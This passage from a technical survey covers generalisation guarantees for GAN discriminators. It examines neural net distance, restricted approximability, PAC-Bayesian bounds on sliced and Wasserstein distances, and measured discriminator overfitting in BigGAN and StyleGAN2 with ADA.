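where $\Lambda$ is the smallest total weight that represents $\log(p/q)$. Take two Gaussians on a line with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means 0.1 apart, and linear critics with slope at most 1. The critics' distance is 0.1 for any $\sigma$. The log density ratio has slope $0.1/\sigma^2$, so the sum of the two divergences is $0.01/\sigma^2$. That is 0.01 nats when $\sigma = 1$ and 100 nats when $\sigma = 0.01$.

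Images concentrate in small regions of pixel space, so their densities are closer to the second case. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be why Danihelka and colleagues' critic-trained generator encoded held-out faces so badly. If the generator has memorised a finite sample from a continuous $P$, the divergence is infinite.

### Critics designed for a class of generators

Corollary 3.2 considers a generator that outputs a finite list of images. The critic doesn't need to detect such a generator if the architecture rules it out. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2018) therefore requires only restricted approximability, which means that the critics distinguish $P$ from distributions in one generator class $\mathcal G$ about as well as the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions can.

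For Gaussians in $D$ dimensions with bounded means and covariances, single-neuron critics are enough to ensure that a small neural distance implies a small Wasserstein-1 distance. Up to constants, the neural distance is at least $\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}$ times the Wasserstein-1 distance, where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are lower and upper bounds on the standard deviation in any direction. For spherical Gaussians in 100 dimensions, the neural distance therefore understates the Wasserstein-1 distance by at most a factor of about ten, up to the same constants.

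Their main example is the invertible neural network, a generator that maps noise to images one-to-one and has as many noise variables as pixel values. The argument has three steps:

1. The inverse of such a generator is itself a neural network, so another network with one more layer can compute the log density $\log q(x)$. The weight matrices' determinants contribute only a constant, which fits into the final bias.
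2. The critics are differences between two of these networks. If $P$ also belongs to $\mathcal G$, one critic equals $\log(p/q)$, so the neural distance is at least $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$.
3. For these generators, the sum of the two divergences is at least a constant times the squared Wasserstein-1 distance.

A small neural distance then implies a small Wasserstein distance, so a generator that misses many well-separated kinds of image cannot have a small neural distance. The sampling error is of order $\sqrt{D^4\log n/(\gamma^4 n)}$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest standard deviation among the noise variables. It is polynomial in the dimension, but with $\gamma = 1$ and $D = 3{,}072$ it falls below 1 only at around $3\times10^{15}$ images. The assumption that $P$ belongs to $\mathcal G$ is also doubtful for photographs. Bai and colleagues infer from the poor likelihoods of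 GAN-trained invertible networks that invertible networks probably cannot generate real images exactly. They extend the result to generators with fewer noise variables than pixels, using a distance computed after blurring both distributions with Gaussian noise.

In experiments on a circle and a spiral in the plane, they trained a Wasserstein GAN with ordinary networks. At intervals they trained a new critic on fresh samples, and the distance estimated with it rose and fell with the Wasserstein distance. They conjecture that real GANs lose diversity because optimisation fails to make the neural distance small, rather than because a small distance is uninformative. As anecdotal support, they note that a well-trained new discriminator can often distinguish a GAN's images from real ones. If a new discriminator could also have done so for the GANs that Arora and Zhang tested, the duplicates do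 not show that a critic of that size would have failed to detect the loss of diversity.

Bai and colleagues had to restrict the generator class because an arbitrary network might implement a pseudorandom function. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that this concern is justified if local pseudorandom generators exist. These functions stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from random, and each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

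Under that assumption, for a broad family of distributions $P$, there is a generator of constant depth and polynomial size whose output distribution stays a constant Wasserstein distance from $P$, yet every critic of polynomial size, depth and steepness gives the two distributions almost the same mean score. This holds with unlimited data, for critics much larger than the generator, and even when another network could generate $P$ exactly. The theorem proves that such generators exist, but it gives no reason to think gradient descent would find one.

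### Can a limited critic prevent memorisation?

Arora and colleagues treat a critic's failure to distinguish $P$ from $\hat P$ as a defect. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, explicitly disagree and call it an advantage. The generator trains on $\hat P$, so a critic that could easily separate $\hat P$ from $P$ would push the generator towards memorising the sample.

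To isolate the critic's effect, they remove the generator network and train a probability density $p_t$ directly on the cube $[0,1]^D$. The critic is a weighted average of random neurons, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{w,b}[a(w,b)\max(w\cdot x+b,0)]$. Training changes only the weights $a$, with a penalty on their mean square. If the critic always reaches its optimum before the density moves, the density follows

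$$\frac{dp_t}{dt} = k * (\hat P - P_t),$$

where $k*$ is a smoothing operation defined by the random neurons. Compare this run with an imaginary one that uses $P$ in place of $\hat P$. The two densities separate at a rate no greater than the largest difference between a single neuron's mean on $\hat P$ and on $P$. In Corollary 3.2 a small difference of this kind lets a memorising generator pass, whereas here it slows the approach to memorisation.

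Yang and E's Theorem 2 adds this gap to the error of the imaginary run. After projecting $p_t$ back to a valid density, they obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$W_2(P,P_t) \le \sqrt D\left(\frac{A}{\sqrt t} + \frac{C\,t}{\sqrt n}\right), \qquad C = 4\sqrt{2\ln 2D} + \sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

$W_2$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared transport distances and takes the square root. $A$ measures how hard it is for the critic class to represent the difference between the real and initial densities, and the theorem requires it to be finite. As training proceeds, the first term falls and the second rises. Stopping at a time of order $n^{1/3}$ balances them and gives an error of order $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data in any dimension. If training continues indefinitely, the density converges to $\hat P$.

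The exponent is far better than the one for the full Wasserstein distance, but the bound is loose at ordinary sample sizes. With $A = 1$, $D = 3{,}072$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 50,000 images, the best stopping time gives a bound of 84% of the largest possible distance, the cube's diagonal. Letting the critic and the density learn at similar speeds, with a weaker penalty on the critic, slows the rate to $n^{-1/8}$.

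The two results are compatible. Arora and colleagues show that a small neural distance is consistent with memorisation, and Yang and E show that one training path avoids it for a while. An engineer who knows only the final distance cannot tell whether the model has memorised the training sample. Early stopping protects only against moving towards that sample. The GANs that Arora and Zhang tested produced duplicates that were not training images, and a model without a generator network cannot explain why.

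### Refining a finished generator

A discriminator can also correct a generator after training. Husain and colleagues start from any generator $Q$ and fit a critic $h^*$ that maximises the f-GAN objective over a class $\mathcal H$. The maximum is $D_{\varphi,\mathcal H}(P,Q)$. They multiply the density of $Q$ at each $x$ by $(\varphi')^{-1}(h^*(x))$. With log loss, this factor is $\eta/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the discriminator's probability that $x$ is real. Outputs that look real to the discriminator become more common, and the others become rarer.

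For a convex class that is closed under adding constants, an earlier duality theorem states that $D_{\varphi,\mathcal H}(P,Q)$ is the minimum of $d_{\mathcal H}(P,\bar Q) + D_\varphi(\bar Q\|Q)$ over all distributions $\bar Q$. Husain and colleagues prove, under conditions on $\varphi$, that the refined generator $Q^{\mathcal H}$ attains this minimum. Rearranging gives the exact distance that remains:

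$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q^{\mathcal H}) = D_{\varphi,\mathcal H}(P,Q) - D_\varphi(Q^{\mathcal H}\|Q).$$

Suppose half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, while the generator produces 80% cats and 20% dogs. The divergence is KL, and each critic's scores for cats and dogs can differ by at most 1. The original distance is 0.3. The best critic scores dogs 1 higher than cats, and reweighting raises the share of dogs to 40.5%. The objective is 0.205 and the divergence between the refined and original generators is 0.109, so the remaining distance is 0.095. If the scores can differ by 2, the refined generator matches the real distribution $P$ exactly.

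Reweighting can correct an imbalance between the kinds of image $Q$ produces, but it cannot add a missing kind. A generator that outputs only cats would still output only cats after reweighting, however good the discriminator was.

In practice the critic trains on $\hat P$. Theorem 2 applies the identity to $\hat P$ and adds the sampling error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q^{\mathcal H}) \le D_{\varphi,\mathcal H}(\hat P,Q) - D_\varphi(Q^{\mathcal H}\|Q) + 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H) + S\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

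where $S$ is the largest difference between any two scores of one critic. (Husain and colleagues print $\mathfrak R_n$ without the factor 2, which the usual proof requires, and twice the largest absolute score in place of $S$. A class closed under adding constants has no largest score, so both sampling terms need critics shifted to a common baseline, which changes no difference in means.)

A richer class lets the refined generator move further from $Q$ and fit $\hat P$ more closely, but it also raises the complexity term. In the example, allowing scores to differ by 2 instead of 1 removes the remaining distance on the population but doubles both sampling terms. Husain and colleagues therefore recommend expressive but regularised discriminators. Their bound alone is not enough to choose between two classes, because changing $\mathcal H$ also changes the distance on the left-hand side.

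The theorem assumes an optimal critic and exact sampling from the refined distribution. A diffusion model can approximate this sampling by adding the gradient of the log reweighting factor at each noise level, but Husain and colleagues note that this needs a further correction to produce exact samples. They report no experiments of their own.

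## What do PAC-Bayesian bounds on the distance itself certify?

A PAC-Bayesian bound on the distance between two distributions can be a lower or an upper bound, depending on its design. *Shedding a PAC-Bayesian Light on Adaptive Sliced-Wasserstein Distances* (Ohana, Nadjahi and colleagues, 2023) puts the posterior over critics and proves that two distributions are at least a certain distance apart. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Generative Models* (Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, 2023) puts the posterior over generators, takes the best critic for each one, and proves that the distributions are at most a certain distance apart. Someone training a generator wants the upper bound, but it is harder to compute and stays above zero even when the generator is perfect.

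### Learning which directions to compare

The sliced Wasserstein distance turns one hard comparison in many dimensions into many easy ones in one dimension. Take a direction $\theta$, a vector of length 1, and replace every image $x$ with the number $\theta\cdot x$. In one dimension, the cheapest way to move one sample onto another pairs the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, so sorting the two lists gives the exact Wasserstein distance. For $n$ points this takes about $n\log n$ steps, against $n^3\log n$ for the ordinary distance. If $P_\theta$ and $Q_\theta$ are the projected distributions and $\rho$ is a distribution over directions, the sliced distance of order $p$ is

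$$\mathrm{SW}_p^p(P,Q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\, W_p^p(P_\theta,Q_\theta).$$

The original version weights all directions equally, but in high dimensions most directions show little of the difference between $P$ and $Q$. Suppose $Q$ is a copy of $P$ in 100 dimensions, shifted by a vector of length 2. The projected shift averages about 0.16 over uniformly random directions, but is 2 along the direction of the shift. Adaptive versions therefore learn $\rho$ from the data. Max-sliced Wasserstein uses the direction with the largest projected distance, and distributional sliced Wasserstein (DSW) learns a distribution spread over directions with large projected distances. A direction combined with the best 1-Lipschitz function of the projected value is a critic, so learning $\rho$ amounts to training a random critic. This random critic can overfit like any other, by favouring directions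 that separate the two samples only by chance.

Ohana and colleagues limit this overfitting with a prior $\pi$ over directions, for example the uniform one. For distributions on a set of diameter $\Delta$ and a $\lambda > 0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{SW}_p^p(P,Q;\rho) \ge \mathrm{SW}_p^p(\hat P,\hat Q;\rho) - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} - \frac{\lambda\Delta^{2p}}{2n} - \frac{C\,p\,\Delta^p}{\sqrt n}.$$

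Projection never increases distances, so with $p=1$ this is also a lower bound on the full Wasserstein-1 distance.

The KL term comes from the usual change of measure. The next term bounds how much the sample distance fluctuates. Replacing one real and one generated point changes it by at most $2\Delta^p/n$, and McDiarmid's inequality converts that into $\lambda\Delta^{2p}/(2n)$. (Replacing the two points separately would halve the term.) The last term corrects for bias, because two samples from the same continuous distribution never coincide, so sample distances are too large on average and a lower bound has to subtract the excess. Ohana and colleagues leave $C$ unspecified, but $C=1$ is enough, because the expected Wasserstein-1 distance between a distribution on an interval of length $\Delta$ and $n$ points drawn from it is at most $\Delta/(2\sqrt n)$.

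They also treat unbounded distributions, for $p=1$. If the tails are no heavier than those of Gaussians with variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$, the fluctuation term becomes $\lambda(\sigma^2+\tau^2)/n$. For heavier tails that satisfy a Bernstein moment condition with parameters $\sigma_\star$ and $b_\star$, the printed term shrinks like $1/n^2$ at fixed $\lambda$. That is too fast, since even the difference between two sample means has a variance of order $1/n$. The constants in their proof instead give $4\lambda\sigma_\star^2/(n-4b_\star\lambda)$.

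For the shifted distributions in 100 dimensions, let $P$ be a standard Gaussian and let $\rho$ concentrate on directions whose cosine with the shift is about 0.5. Replacing the uniform prior with $\rho$ raises the sliced distance from 0.16 to about 1.0, and the KL divergence between them is about 14 nats. With 500 points from each distribution, $\lambda = \sqrt n \approx 22.4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound subtracts 0.64 for the KL divergence, 0.13 for $\ln(1/\delta)$, 0.09 for fluctuations and 0.14 for bias. These deductions total about 1.0, so the lower bound on the distance is about zero. With 10,000 points the deductions fall to 0.23, and the bound certifies a distance of at least 0.77.

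A held-out test does better here too. If the engineer learns $\rho$ on one set of points and tests it on 500 fresh ones, they can set the prior equal to $\rho$, which removes the KL term. With the best $\lambda$, the certified distance is then about 0.64 instead of zero. The held-out test can also certify a single direction, for which the PAC-Bayesian bound is vacuous because the KL divergence from the uniform prior is infinite.

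### Training and testing the directions

Since the inequality holds for every $\rho$, Ohana and colleagues choose $\rho$ by gradient ascent on $\mathrm{SW}_p^p(\hat P,\hat Q;\rho) - \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)/\lambda$, a method they call PAC-SW. In one version, $\rho$ is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which concentrates around a central direction and has an exact formula for the KL divergence. In the other, a neural network transforms uniformly random directions. The KL divergence then has no usable formula, so they estimate it with a discriminator. A suboptimal discriminator tends to underestimate the divergence, which would make the certified distance too large, so this version has no strict guarantee.

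In their first experiment, Ohana and colleagues compared pairs of samples from the same distribution, using 1,000 directions and 30 repetitions. The sliced distance fell towards zero as $n$ grew, more slowly in higher dimensions and for more concentrated $\rho$, and they take this as support for the theory. However, the central direction was chosen at random, independently of the samples. The experiment therefore shows the bias of sample distances but does not test the KL term, which accounts for choosing directions after seeing the data.

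A better test of generalisation used two Gaussians with the same covariance and different means. Ohana and colleagues learned a von Mises–Fisher distribution from 500 points of each, then measured the sliced distance on 2,000 new ones. The learned directions still separated the new points, as did directions learned by DSW, which has no PAC-Bayesian penalty. With neural-network versions of $\rho$, PAC-SW was always among the most discriminative methods on new Gaussian data. On Fashion-MNIST test images of coats and sandals, PAC-SW and DSW both gave larger distances than uniform directions or the single best direction. Learned directions can therefore generalise well, but the PAC-Bayesian penalty may not be the reason, since DSW's directions also generalised without it.

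Ohana and colleagues then trained a generator of MNIST digits with DSW as its loss. The directions are normally relearned for every batch, which here had 512 images. They also tried relearning only every 10 or every 50 batches, which kept the critic frozen while the generator changed. Relearning at every batch reduced the Wasserstein distance to the test set to 29 after about 10,000 seconds. Relearning every 10 batches reached a similar value in half the time, and relearning every 50 was faster still but ended near 32. With the single best direction, updating every 10 batches made training very unstable. The theorem does not predict that a spread of directions tolerated brief freezing better than one direction did, because it concerns a fixed $Q$ and the generator changes $Q$ between updates.

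### An upper bound for random generators

Mbacke and colleagues take the prior $\pi$ and posterior $\rho$ to be distributions over generators, for instance Gaussians over a network's weights. For a generator $g$ with output distribution $Q_g$, let $\hat Q_g$ be a sample of $n$ outputs made from $n$ noise vectors. The loss of $g$ is $d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,\hat Q_g)$, the largest difference in mean score between $n$ real and $n$ generated images over all critics in $\mathcal F$.

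Assume that every critic is 1-Lipschitz and that all real and generated images lie in a set of diameter $\Delta$. Theorem 3.1 states that for any fixed $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\,d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P',\hat Q'_g) \le \mathbb{E}_{g\sim\rho}\,d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,\hat Q_g) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{4n},$$

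where $\hat P'$ and $\hat Q'_g$ are fresh samples of size $n$.

The loss on a sample here is a supremum that depends on all $2n$ images, whereas in the ordinary PAC-Bayesian theorem it is an average over independent examples. The proof works because no single image has much influence on the supremum.

1. Replace one real image $x$ with another, $x'$. A 1-Lipschitz critic's score changes by at most $\Delta$, so its mean over the sample changes by at most $\Delta/n$. Since this holds for every critic, the supremum also changes by at most $\Delta/n$. Replacing one noise vector has the same limit, because the new output also lies in the set of diameter $\Delta$.
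2. Write $Z$ for the sample distance of one fixed generator. It is a function of $2n$ independent variables, and the exponential-moment form of McDiarmid's inequality gives
$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(\mathbb{E}Z-Z)} \le \exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda^2}{8}\cdot 2n\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{n^2}\Big) = e^{\lambda^2\Delta^2/(4n)}.$$
3. Average over generators drawn from the prior, then apply the change of measure and Markov's inequality as for a critic's error. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the theorem.

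The theorem also bounds the true distance. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so $d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q_g) \le \mathbb{E}\,d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P',\hat Q'_g)$, and the theorem's right-hand side is also an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\rho}\,d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q_g)$. By convexity, the bound also applies to the mixture produced by drawing new generator weights for every image, but not to one particular set of weights. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions, the bounded distance is Wasserstein-1. If $\mathcal F$ is a class of small networks, it is the neural net distance, which can be small even when the generated images have lost diversity.

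This guarantee remains valid while the generator adapts to the real images, because it holds for every posterior at once and the loss uses the best critic for each generator. The engineer can also reuse the same noise vectors throughout training. The KL term accounts for all of this, including memorisation.

Suppose the training set is 10,000 draws from the earlier Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, truncated to a ball of diameter 2.2, and the generator outputs stored training points at random. Any two distinct points are about 1.41 apart. A sample of 10,000 outputs misses about 37% of the stored points, so its distance from the training set is about $0.37\times1.41 = 0.52$. Its distance from a fresh real sample is about 1.41. The theorem's bound must allow for this gap of 0.89, so a posterior concentrated on such generators almost always has a KL divergence of at least $10{,}000\times(0.89/2.2)^2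 \approx 1{,}600$ nats.

### How large the margin is

For a given KL divergence, the margin added to the sample distance is smallest at $\lambda = 2\sqrt{n(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))}/\Delta$, where it equals

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance cannot exceed the diameter $\Delta$, so the bound is vacuous once the KL divergence reaches $n$ nats, whatever the value of $\Delta$. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be fixed in advance, but the optimal $\lambda$ depends on the posterior that training produces. An engineer can try several values by dividing $\delta$ among them.

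Mbacke and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for Wasserstein GANs on synthetic datasets. If, for example, the points lie in a region of the plane with diameter 6.4 and $\lambda = n/1024$, the last term of the bound is $6.4^2/(4\times1024) = 0.01$ for any sample size. The KL divergence and $\ln(1/\delta)$ are multiplied by $1024/n$, so with 100,000 points each nat would add about 0.01 to the bound. A posterior 100 nats from the prior would add 1.02, whereas the best $\lambda$ for that posterior would give a total margin of 0.20. A small $\lambda$ keeps the last term negligible but makes the bound increase more as training moves the posterior away from the prior.

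A non-vacuous bound can still be weak in this setting. If the points fill a roughly circular region 6.4 across, a generator that always outputs the centre has a Wasserstein-1 distance of at most 3.2. A certificate of 4 is non-vacuous because it is below the diameter, yet this useless generator would satisfy it. Gaussian data also have no finite diameter, so assuming one requires cutting off the tails and confining the generator's outputs to the same region.

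Choosing the width of the prior involves the same trade-off as for noisy critics. For a generator whose weights move a distance of 1, doubling the standard deviation of the prior and posterior from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the KL divergence from 200 nats to 50. With 100,000 points and $\lambda=n/1024$, that lowers the KL term from 2.05 to 0.51. But it doubles the noise in the generator's weights, and the sample distance may rise by more than the KL term falls. Trying ten widths and keeping the best adds only $\ln(10)/\lambda$ to the bound, or about 0.02 here.

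The bound is much looser for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so the diameter is 28. Even with the best $\lambda$ and all 60,000 training images, the margin would stay below 1 only if the KL divergence were at most about 74 nats. At 10,000 nats, a modest figure for a network with many weights, the margin would be 11.4.

### Replacing the diameter

Mbacke and colleagues' other bound for the Wasserstein distance exploits dimensionality reduction instead of assuming a bounded image space. Suppose, as in the model that Schreuder and colleagues used, that an $L_\ast$-Lipschitz map turns $d_\ast$ uniform random numbers into a real image, and that every generator is an $L$-Lipschitz function of $d$ uniform noise variables. Two real images can then differ by at most $L_\ast\sqrt{d_\ast}$ and two generated ones by at most $L\sqrt d$. Repeating the bounded-differences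 step with these limits changes the last term to

$$\frac{\lambda\,(L_\ast^2 d_\ast + L^2 d)}{8n}.$$

With ten variables and a Lipschitz constant of 2 on both sides, $\Delta^2$ in the original term is effectively replaced by 40. The space of colour images with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 has a squared diameter of 3,072, so using 40 instead makes the term about 77 times smaller. The range of a pixel is known, but $L_\ast$ and $d_\ast$ describe an unobserved process, so their values have to be guessed, and the certificate is only as reliable as that guess.

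For total variation, the critics take values in $[0,1]$ and need not be Lipschitz. Replacing one image changes a mean score by at most $1/n$, so the last term is $\lambda/(4n)$. Mbacke and colleagues apply their total-variation result to Energy-Based GANs, in which the discriminator assigns low energy to images that look real. But the full total variation between two finite samples from continuous distributions is always 1, because no image occurs in both. The bound is therefore vacuous even for a perfect generator, unless $\mathcal F$ is a limited class of critics, in which case it certifies a neural net distance instead of total variation.

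### The floor set by finite samples

The Wasserstein version has a milder form of the same problem. The left-hand side of Theorem 3.1 is an expected distance between two finite samples, which is positive even when $Q_g = P$. For the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, the expected Wasserstein-1 distance between two samples of size $n$ is about $0.44/\sqrt n$, or 0.0044 for 10,000 points. The distance can be large in high dimensions. For the Gaussian in Arora and colleagues' lemma, it stays above 1.1 at any sample size polynomial in the dimension, so a perfect generator would almost always receive a certificate above 1.1.

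The floor also explains how the margin can be of order $n^{-1/2}$ even though rates for learning distributions in high dimensions are much slower. The margin limits how far a sample distance lies from its mean. The dimension affects how far that mean lies above the true distance, and the measured distance on the right-hand side already includes this excess. The upper bound is valid without a correction because the excess only makes it larger, but the certificate cannot fall faster than the excess does.

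In their 2019 paper on GANs and autoencoders, Husain and colleagues write the two effects as separate terms. Their bound for f-GANs with Lipschitz critics adds an error of order

$$n^{-1/s_X} + n^{-1/s_G} + \Delta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$$

to the distance measured on samples, where $s_X$ and $s_G$ reflect the intrinsic dimensions of the real and generated distributions. If both are 20, then with 60,000 images each of the first two terms is about 0.58 before constants. The last is $0.007\Delta$.

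The lower bound from sliced distances avoids the slow rate because every comparison is one-dimensional. Its bias correction is of order $n^{-1/2}$ regardless of the number of pixels. However, the bound still depends on the dimension through the KL divergence. In 3,072 dimensions, a uniform distribution over the directions within 45 degrees of a chosen one has a KL divergence of about 1,070 nats from the uniform prior. With 10,000 points, the KL and fluctuation terms then subtract at least $0.46\Delta$.

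Using a class of small critics lowers the smallest value the upper bound can take. When the generator is perfect and the class contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, the expected sample distance is at most $2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$. The Rademacher bound adds the same quantity as an explicit penalty. Mbacke and colleagues' bound has no such penalty because a flexible critic class already raises the measured distance.

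### What a valid certificate has to compute

The upper bound requires the true supremum $d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,\hat Q_g)$, but a trained critic usually attains less. If the supremum is 0.50 and gradient descent finds a critic that attains 0.35, using 0.35 makes the upper bound 0.15 too low. The lower bound is safer because sorting finds the best one-dimensional critic exactly, and a poor choice of directions only makes the certified distance smaller.

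For the full Wasserstein distance, an engineer can compute the certificate without a critic. Any one-to-one matching between the real and generated samples gives an upper bound on their distance, so the average distance between matched images can replace the supremum. The best matching gives the exact distance between the samples and takes about $n^3\log n$ steps to find, which is feasible for a few thousand points but quickly becomes slow for larger samples. The certificate also requires averaging this distance over generators drawn from $\rho$, and using a finite number of draws adds sampling error. For a neural net distance, a matching still gives a valid bound if the critics are 1-Lipschitz, but the bound may be very loose.

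The proof also requires a known limit on the critics' slopes, without which the value of the last term is unknown. Many Wasserstein GANs use a gradient penalty, which raises the critic's loss when its slope differs from 1 at random points between real and generated images. This encourages a slope near 1 at the sampled points but guarantees nothing elsewhere. If the slopes can reach 3, one image can change a mean score by $3\Delta/n$, and the last term grows ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.09 in the example with diameter 6.4.

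One remedy is to constrain each layer's spectral norm. If the activation functions are 1-Lipschitz, the product of these norms bounds the slope of the whole network. Clipping the critic's output also works, because the proof uses the Lipschitz condition only to limit the range of scores. Clipping scores to an interval of length $r$ gives a last term of $\lambda r^2/(4n)$, however steep the network is. The certificate then applies to the distance defined by the clipped critics. That distance may understate the Wasserstein distance, because the clipped critics may not include every 1-Lipschitz function.

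### Later work

Several later results concern generative models trained without a critic. Mbacke, Clerc and Germain (2023), in *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory*, prove a bound for posteriors that depend on an individual example, as a variational autoencoder's encoder does, and use it to upper-bound reconstruction error on new data. Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025), in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, use information-theoretic tools to analyse variational autoencoders and diffusion models jointly. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) derives guarantees that account for the training algorithm.

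*Adaptive Learning of the Latent Space of Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) is closer to the adversarial setting but does not use PAC-Bayes. It trains a Wasserstein GAN variant on an objective whose population value upper-bounds the Wasserstein-1 distance between the real and generated distributions. It then bounds the gap between the objective's sample and population values, following Arora and colleagues' definition of generalisation. A small objective value on the training sample therefore limits the Wasserstein-1 distance for a single generator, without a posterior over weights.

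## How far apart are a critic's training and held-out scores in practice?

The gap can be very large. In one case from 2018, discriminators classified more than 98% of their training photographs as real, but only 50% to 55% of held-out photographs. Discriminators overfit mainly to the real images, because the generator supplies new samples at every step while the same real images are reused.

### Measuring the gap

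An engineer sets aside some real images before training and shows them to neither network. At any checkpoint, the discriminator then has three mean scores: one on training images, one on held-out images and one on new generated images. Suppose these are 2.0, 0.5 and $-1.0$. The discriminator reports a difference of 3.0 between real and generated images, but on held-out images the difference is only 1.5. The other 1.5 comes from fitting the particular training sample. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, express this as a ratio,

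$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}} D - \mathbb{E}_{\text{held-out}} D}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}} D - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}} D},$$

which is 0.5 here. It is 0 without overfitting, and 1 when the discriminator scores held-out photographs no higher than generated ones.

A valid uniform bound covers the trained discriminator, so it cannot be smaller than the numerator, apart from sampling error.

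A different network might separate held-out images from generated ones better than the original critic does, so a second test is to train a fresh critic to do this. Strictly, this takes two held-out sets, one to train the fresh critic and one to score it. The difference between its mean scores on the second set and on generated images is then a lower bound on the neural net distance, up to sampling error. Training and scoring on the same held-out images gives a value that is too high, because the fresh critic can overfit them too.

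### BigGAN's discriminator

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained BigGAN on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The discriminator's loss approached zero during training, so they tested it on ImageNet's validation images to check whether it had memorised the training images. Its accuracy was above 98% on training images and between 50% and 55% on validation images, whichever regulariser they used.

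They call the held-out accuracy no better than random guessing, but that depends on how many generated images the discriminator accepts as real. Its near-zero loss suggests that it accepts very few. If it accepted 2% of them and 52% of validation images, the total variation between real and generated images would be at least about 0.5. A discriminator can therefore memorise its training set and still detect real flaws in the generator.

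The gap of at least 0.43 is far larger than the sampling error on 50,000 validation images. Unless the training set was a very unlucky draw, every valid uniform bound for these discriminators' yes-or-no outputs must be at least about 0.43. Loose proofs therefore only partly explain why such bounds are weak for large critics.

The generator still achieved a record Inception Score, a classifier-based measure of image quality in which higher is better, of 166.5 against a previous best of 52.5. Brock and colleagues argue that the discriminator is meant to turn the training data into a useful signal and need not generalise. They tried regularising it with the R1 penalty, which adds the squared gradient of the discriminator's score at real images to its loss. At strength 10 the penalty stopped training from collapsing but lowered the Inception Score by 45%, and at strength 1 it lowered the score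 by 20%. Dropout also made training more stable but reduced image quality, so they let training collapse and used checkpoints from before the collapse.

### Overfitting on smaller datasets

Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, a face generator, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 portraits. In each run, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) improved at first and then worsened, and it began to worsen sooner with fewer images. This happened when the discriminator's scores for training and generated images had largely stopped overlapping. Meanwhile, the discriminator's accuracy on a separate validation set dropped, and its scores for validation images moved towards those for generated images.

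Shrinking the discriminator did not prevent this and generally made the images worse. Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) instead randomly shifts, rotates and recolours every real and generated image before it reaches the discriminator. The generator can still learn to produce clean images if the distribution of altered images determines the original distribution. Rotating every image by a uniformly random multiple of 90 degrees breaks this condition because all four orientations become equally common, but skipping the rotation some of the time restores it by keeping upright images the most common. In experiments, alterations rarely leaked into the generator's output when each was applied with a probability below 0.8.

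ADA adjusts that probability during training. Because $r_v$ uses up scarce images for validation, the standard version instead tracks the average sign of the discriminator's scores on training images, with a target of 0.6, which means 80% of those scores are positive. This average measures the discriminator's confidence rather than the gap between training and held-out scores, since a discriminator facing a poor generator could score every real image above zero without overfitting.

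ADA lowered the FID from 57.26 to 18.22 on 1,336 portraits from an art museum, and from 97.72 to 15.71 on 1,944 overlapping crops of breast-tissue images. With 140,000 faces (70,000 images and their mirror images), every type of augmentation was harmful. With 2,000 faces, the FID began to worsen once the augmentation probability passed about 0.5, although the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) repeats the conclusion that ADA stops overfitting even on small datasets. FID is also a poor test for memorisation at this size, because with 1,000 faces ADA's FID equalled that of a hypothetical generator that copied the training set.

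### A fresh critic as a test for memorisation

Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, looked for a measure that a model could not beat by copying its training data. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10, then trained a new convolutional critic to distinguish the GAN's outputs from real images. For comparison, they repeated the test with the training set in place of those outputs.

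| Measure | GAN | Copied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Fresh critic, training images (lower is better) | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| Fresh critic, test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |

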